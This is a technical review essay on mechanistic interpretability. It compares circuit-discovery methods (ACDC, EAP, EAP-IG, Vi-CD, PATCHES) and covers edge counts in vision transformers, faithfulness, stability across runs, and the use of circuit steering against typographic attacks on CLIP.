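(The paper says that ACDC's cost grows exponentially with the number of components. But ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows only with roughly the square of the number of components.)

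EAP matched human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three language tasks and worse on the third. However, its scores approximate real patching effects poorly. On one task, they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and Syed and colleagues estimate that EAP overstated the importance of edges by about a factor of two. They found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than using EAP alone.

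A gradient can also miss an important edge entirely. Suppose that an edge's value $e$ drops from 1 to 0 and that $L = \min(1, 2e)$. Removing the edge lowers $L$ from 1 to 0, but the curve is flat at $e = 1$, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov address this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the normal input. In the example, the slopes at $e$ = 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, which gives the correct size of effect. (EAP-IG actually varies the model's input and not a single edge, but the principle is the same.)

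*Have Faith in Faithfulness* also shows that a circuit can contain most of a known circuit's components without being faithful. A circuit is faithful if the model performs about as well with only that circuit intact. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the human-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On the number task, faithfulness was 51%.

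On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit found by real patching than EAP-IG's did. Yet EAP's circuit performed much worse, probably because it was missing one edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

### Vi-CD: a circuit search for vision transformers

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) introduce Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), an adaptation of ACDC to ViTs. They present it as the first edge-based circuit search for these models.

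To keep the search manageable, they give each block one shared attention input, which sums the outputs of all earlier components and passes the result to every head in the block. An edge can therefore run from a head in block 3 to the attention input of block 7, but not to a particular head there, so the circuit doesn't show which of block 7's heads use the information.

The paper lists the types of edge but not their total. A ViT with 12 blocks of 12 heads has the following numbers:

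| From | To | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Input | attention inputs | 12 |
| Input | MLP layers | 12 |
| Heads | attention inputs of later blocks | 792 |
| Heads | MLP layers of the same or later blocks | 936 |
| MLP layers | attention inputs of later blocks | 66 |
| MLP layers | later MLP layers | 66 |
| Heads | logits | 144 |
| MLP layers | logits | 12 |
| Input | logits | 1 |
| **Total** | | **2,041** |

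The 792, for example, is 12 × (11 + 10 + … + 1), because the heads of block 1 can write to 11 later attention inputs, those of block 2 to 10, and so on. As a check on the method, counting separate query, key and value inputs for every head gives 32,491 edges, which agrees with the 32,000 reported for GPT-2 Small, a model with the same numbers of layers and heads. With one input per head, the total would be 11,611, so sharing the input makes the graph 5.7 times smaller. Żukowska and colleagues give the reduction as roughly the number of heads, 12, but that holds only for the edges that end at attention layers.

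For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 ImageNet photographs that the model classifies correctly. The corrupted version of each is an inpainted copy without the object, taken from the ForAug dataset. If $C$ is the circuit, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{(u \to v) \in C} r_u \; + \sum_{(u \to v) \notin C} \tilde r_u,$$

where $\tilde r_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the inpainted copy and $r_u$ is its output in the current run.

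The printed formula defines $r_u$ as the output on the original photograph. Taken literally, this would fix every sender at its normal value, so only edges that end at the logits could affect the answer. ACDC instead recomputes each sender's output from its remaining inputs, and Vi-CD presumably does the same.

Vi-CD removes an edge if doing so lowers the target class's logit by less than a threshold. The appendix states the rule the other way round, apparently by mistake. The thresholds vary by class, from 0.016 to 0.072 for the ordinary ViT-B, and Żukowska and colleagues chose them so that circuits keep over 80% of performance. If the threshold applies to each removal separately, as in ACDC, small losses can add up. Removing 1,800 edges that each lower the logit by 0.05 would lower it by 90 in total. Żukowska and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness separately, as the circuit's accuracy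 on the target class.

A logit also differs from KL divergence in how it treats edges that hold a class back. Take the earlier example in which "zebra" leads "horse" by 3.0, head A contributes 2.0, head B partly cancels A, and head E acts only through A. Suppose that removing an edge sets its value to zero and that the search removes any edge whose loss is below 0.1:

| Edge tested | Lead before | Lead after | Decision |
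|---|---|---|---|
| A to logits | 3.0 | 1.0 | keep |
| B to logits | 3.0 | 2.5 | keep |
| E to logits | 3.0 | 3.0 | remove |
| A to B | 3.0 | 4.2 | remove |
| E to A | 4.2 | 2.6 | keep |

The finished circuit gives a lead of 4.2, more than the full model's. It lacks the edge through which B suppresses A, because removing that edge only increased the zebra's lead. Under KL divergence, this change would count as a departure from the full model. It isn't clear whether Vi-CD counts such increases against a removal. If it doesn't, its circuits show what supports a class but omit what suppresses it.

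### How small the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on the image encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. On the ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200 by the count above. They were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from EAP-IG, the best of the other methods. Plain EAP did hardly better than removing edges at random. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD's circuits were again accurate with very few edges, while the other methods needed a much larger share.

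EAP had mostly beaten ACDC in the language-model tests. The results reversed partly because those tests measured how closely circuits matched ones found by humans, while this one measures faithfulness. Inpainting may also make the gradient estimate less accurate, because a linear approximation is least reliable for large changes. Removing a zebra can alter dozens of patches at once, whereas changing a name alters one word in a sentence.

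Near-perfect accuracy is also easier to reach here than it sounds, because all the test images for a circuit belong to its target class. A "zebra" circuit that output "zebra" for every photograph would score 100%. Testing it on photographs of horses would reveal the problem. Żukowska and colleagues ran a related test, merging the circuits for two classes, and report that the merged circuits can distinguish the two without any training. This is good evidence that the circuits carry information about the image and don't simply raise one logit.

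Their other two-class experiment suggests that much of a circuit is not specific to its class. When they searched for circuits directly on mixed sets of images from two classes, most of the edges they found were also in the separate circuits of both classes. The same edges may carry information about stripes in one photograph and spots in another, so a list of edges alone reveals little about what distinguishes the classes.

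The inpainted copy keeps the original image's background. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the search concentrate on the object. But the disabled edges still carry the background's evidence for the class, which can help the circuit classify the image correctly. The circuit's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with the full model's accuracy on the inpainted copies, which is the accuracy of a circuit with no edges.

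In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid corrupted inputs altogether. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and rank components by how much they contribute to the directions the gradients share. On 12 language tasks, the method did about as well as the EAP methods or better. For images, different photographs of a zebra could replace the paraphrases, although they differ much more than two wordings of a sentence do.

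### Several circuits for one class

Żukowska and colleagues tested how stable the circuits are by running Vi-CD 20 times for each class on different samples of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits) of 0.6 to 0.8. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing 75% to 89% of their edges. Two random circuits that each contain a tenth of the graph would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the agreement is substantial but far from complete.

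They also report that 34.5% of all edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. They don't state which total this percentage is based on. It is presumably the number of edges that appeared in at least one run, because a circuit with under 10% of the graph's edges can't contain 34.5% of them.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. If several groups of edges can do the same job, small differences between samples determine which group survives, as with the two stripe-detecting heads. They suggest thinking of a distribution over plausible circuits instead of one true circuit.

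Redundancy probably explains part of the disagreement, but so does sampling noise. The similarity rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, with no reported sign of levelling off. If it kept rising with 500 images, more of the disagreement at 128 would be due to edges whose measured effect happened to fall just above or below the threshold, and less to interchangeable pathways.

Edges from heads to later attention inputs and MLP layers are the least stable. In both models, most of them appeared in fewer than half the runs. They make up 1,728 of the 2,041 edges, so a drawing of a single circuit is not a reliable wiring diagram of the class.

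Differences between classes are visible despite this variation. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. The revolver circuit overlaps most with the circuits for rifles.

### Steering as a causal check

A circuit that carries a certain kind of information should provide a way to remove that information. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks on OpenCLIP, in which a word written on a picture makes the model name the word instead of the object. To find each word's circuit, they used the picture with the word as the normal input and the picture without it as the corrupted input.

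For each component in the circuit, they then averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without the word, which gives a direction $v$ for each patch position. When the model processes a new picture, they change the component's output $h$ at that position to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

leaving out a tiny constant in the denominator. With $\alpha = 1$, this removes whatever the output contains in the direction of the written word, and it changes nothing if the output points the other way. The table gives results before and after steering, averaged over 13 attack words.

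| Text on the picture | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 39.1% → 2.8% |
| Many small words | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 39.4% → 1.6% |
| Words along the border | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 39.5% → 3.1% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the accuracies are more informative than the last column. For large and small words, the model regains about 15 points of accuracy on attacked pictures and loses less than 1.5 on ordinary ones.

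Steering the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less. Steering only edges outside the circuit didn't reduce attack success until the model's accuracy had collapsed, and at some settings it made the attacks more successful. These controls are the best evidence that Vi-CD finds edges with a specific role.

In a second experiment, the researchers steered with the circuits for weapon classes on RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts danger-related words into captions and counts how often the model wrongly picks those captions. Steering lowered the rate of wrong picks from 11.68% to about 5%. Steering random edges as a control also lowered it, to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on having the right circuit.

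The steering may test the choice of components more than the choice of edges. The paper describes steering as a change to the sender's output. If the change is applied there, every later component receives it, including components that the circuit doesn't connect to that sender. Steering the same senders along different outgoing edges would show whether the choice of edges matters beyond the choice of components.

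### Circuits made of neurons

Before Vi-CD, most circuits in work on vision models connected single neurons or channels. Such circuits usually follow a visual concept, such as a colour or a shape, whereas Vi-CD follows a class score. Rajaram and colleagues (2024) build one circuit from a few example images. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), their method multiplies activations by gradients to estimate how strongly neurons in neighbouring layers are connected.

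Kwon and colleagues produce several circuits for one image. They start from neurons whose response to the image is in the top 1% of their responses to all images. They set such a neuron to zero and record which neurons in the next layer respond less. They keep a connection only if the two neurons also respond most strongly to many of the same images. The search then continues from the newly added neurons.

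This method found 17 circuits in a ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. In a ViT-B/32, one circuit for a photograph of a cauliflower responded to round shapes, from balls, flowers and hot-air balloons to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

The logit lens would have trouble with a circuit like this, since ImageNet has no class for roundness. But these circuits are coherent partly because the second test admits only neurons that respond most strongly to the same images. ViTs add another complication, because Kwon and colleagues treat each hidden dimension as a neuron. If these dimensions are entries of the residual stream, zeroing one lowers the same entry in the next layer simply because the stream carries it forward. A chain of connected neurons could then be little more than one value persisting across layers.

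### The edges that a readout scores

Direct logit attribution scores only the 157 edges in Vi-CD's graph that end at the logits, or 7.7% of the total. Every path from the pixels to the answer ends with one of these edges, but their scores don't measure the other 1,884 edges, which determine what the components write.

For the 157 edges, readout and circuit search should agree almost exactly. The search begins at the logits, while every other edge is intact. Removing component $u$'s edge to the logits replaces its contribution on the photograph, $d_u(x)$, with its contribution on the inpainted copy, $d_u(\tilde x)$. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the target logit falls by

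$$d_u(x) - d_u(\tilde x).$$

The first stage of Vi-CD is therefore close to direct attribution with a cut-off, if one subtracts the contribution on the inpainted copy. Without the subtraction, the two methods can disagree even when both are correct. For example, a head that recognises savannah might add 1.5 to the "zebra" logit on both versions of the picture. Direct attribution would rank the head highly, but removing its edge to the logit would change nothing, so the circuit would not include that edge.

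The agreement ends there, because a circuit made only of logit edges does not work. If one keeps all 157 of them and removes the rest, every component computes its output from the inpainted copy, so the model classifies a picture with no zebra in it. (The edge from the input to the logits doesn't help, since it carries the class token's starting vector, which is the same for all images.) Information about the zebra can enter only through the 24 edges from the input to the attention inputs and MLP layers. No readout of direct contributions scores these edges, and EAP's circuit for subject–verb agreement probably failed because it lacked an edge of this kind.

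The second-order effects that Gandelsman's team measured in CLIP follow an MLP layer's output through later attention heads. In this graph, that adds the 66 edges from MLP layers to attention inputs, bringing the total to 223, or 11% of all edges.

The patch readout doesn't correspond to any edge in the graph, because an ordinary ViT classifier has no connection from a patch token to the logits.

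The typographic circuits suggest that the unscored edges matter in practice. Steering only the edges that end in early layers, none of which end at the logits, lowered attack success substantially. In OpenCLIP models, the last four attention layers make nearly all the direct contributions that distinguish one image from another. Someone using direct attribution to look for the effect of the written word would therefore probably find the late heads that pass it on and miss the early components where steering works.

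### Building a circuit from a ranking

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, compared circuits from a search with circuits built from a ranking of components. Their model isn't a ViT. It is an encoder–decoder transformer that receives numerical data and writes a formula that fits them. The circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers in the encoder, and each is responsible for one symbol in the formula, such as "sin".

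Their search method, PATCHES, uses an evolutionary algorithm to test many sets of components at once. With mean ablation, it found a circuit of 57 components for "sin". For the comparison, they ranked components by what they call direct logit attribution and restored them in that order to a fully ablated encoder. They had to restore almost all of them before the circuit was faithful, and the first 50 brought no improvement.

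This is weaker evidence against readouts than it appears, because the study uses the term differently. It ablates one component at a time, lets the effect pass through the rest of the model, and ranks components by the change in the logit. This measures a total effect and never projects a component's output through the output head. The result therefore shows that ablating components one at a time can be a poor guide to a circuit. Redundant components would rank low, and restoring high-ranked ones achieves nothing until they form a complete path from input to output. A ranking by true direct contributions would also have this problem of incomplete paths.

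Van Breda and Acar trained small linear-style probes to detect from a component's output whether the formula contains a given symbol, using ten components inside each circuit and ten outside it. For "sin", the average accuracy was 94% inside and 93% outside. The difference was significant only for "log", at 96% inside and 88% outside. Most components outside the circuits therefore held the information too, and a probe could not have picked out the components the model needed.

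Two of their results also bear on Vi-CD. A greedy search, which removes components one after another as ACDC removes edges, usually gave larger circuits than PATCHES (75 components versus 61 for "cos"). Vi-CD's circuits may therefore still contain edges that a better search would drop. Only 13 of the 28 circuits that PATCHES found were faithful, complete and minimal by the study's criteria. A circuit is complete in this sense if ablating it makes the model fail. A faithful circuit can be incomplete when a second set of components can do the same job.

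### A comparison for vision transformers

Żukowska and colleagues don't compare their circuits with a logit lens or with direct attribution, although their data would make this easy. For each class, one could compute every component's direct contribution to the target logit on the 128 photographs, subtract its contribution on the inpainted copies, and rank the components by the average difference. One could then compare this with a ranking of edges by how many of the class's 20 circuits include them.

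The two rankings should match closely for edges that end at the logits. If they don't, the likely causes are the normalisation, whose divisor changes as the search removes edges, or instability near the threshold. This comparison mainly checks that both methods work as the algebra predicts.

The informative test is whether components with large direct contributions also keep more of their edges to later attention inputs and MLP layers. Late heads have few such edges, so the readout and the search can't differ much on them. An early head like E has no direct contribution, so the readout would miss it however often the search kept its edge to A. Repeating the comparison block by block would show how far back from the output a direct contribution still predicts membership in the circuit.

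The logit lens needs a slightly different test, because it reads states rather than components. One could find the block after which the correct class first ranks highest in the class token, then remove all the circuit's edges that end in earlier blocks. Accuracy would almost certainly collapse, since those edges bring in the image. A useful control would remove only the edges' effect on the class token and keep their effect on the patch tokens. *Lab Note* found, by shuffling class tokens, that the network hardly uses them before the last layers, and this control would show whether that also holds within a single class's circuit.
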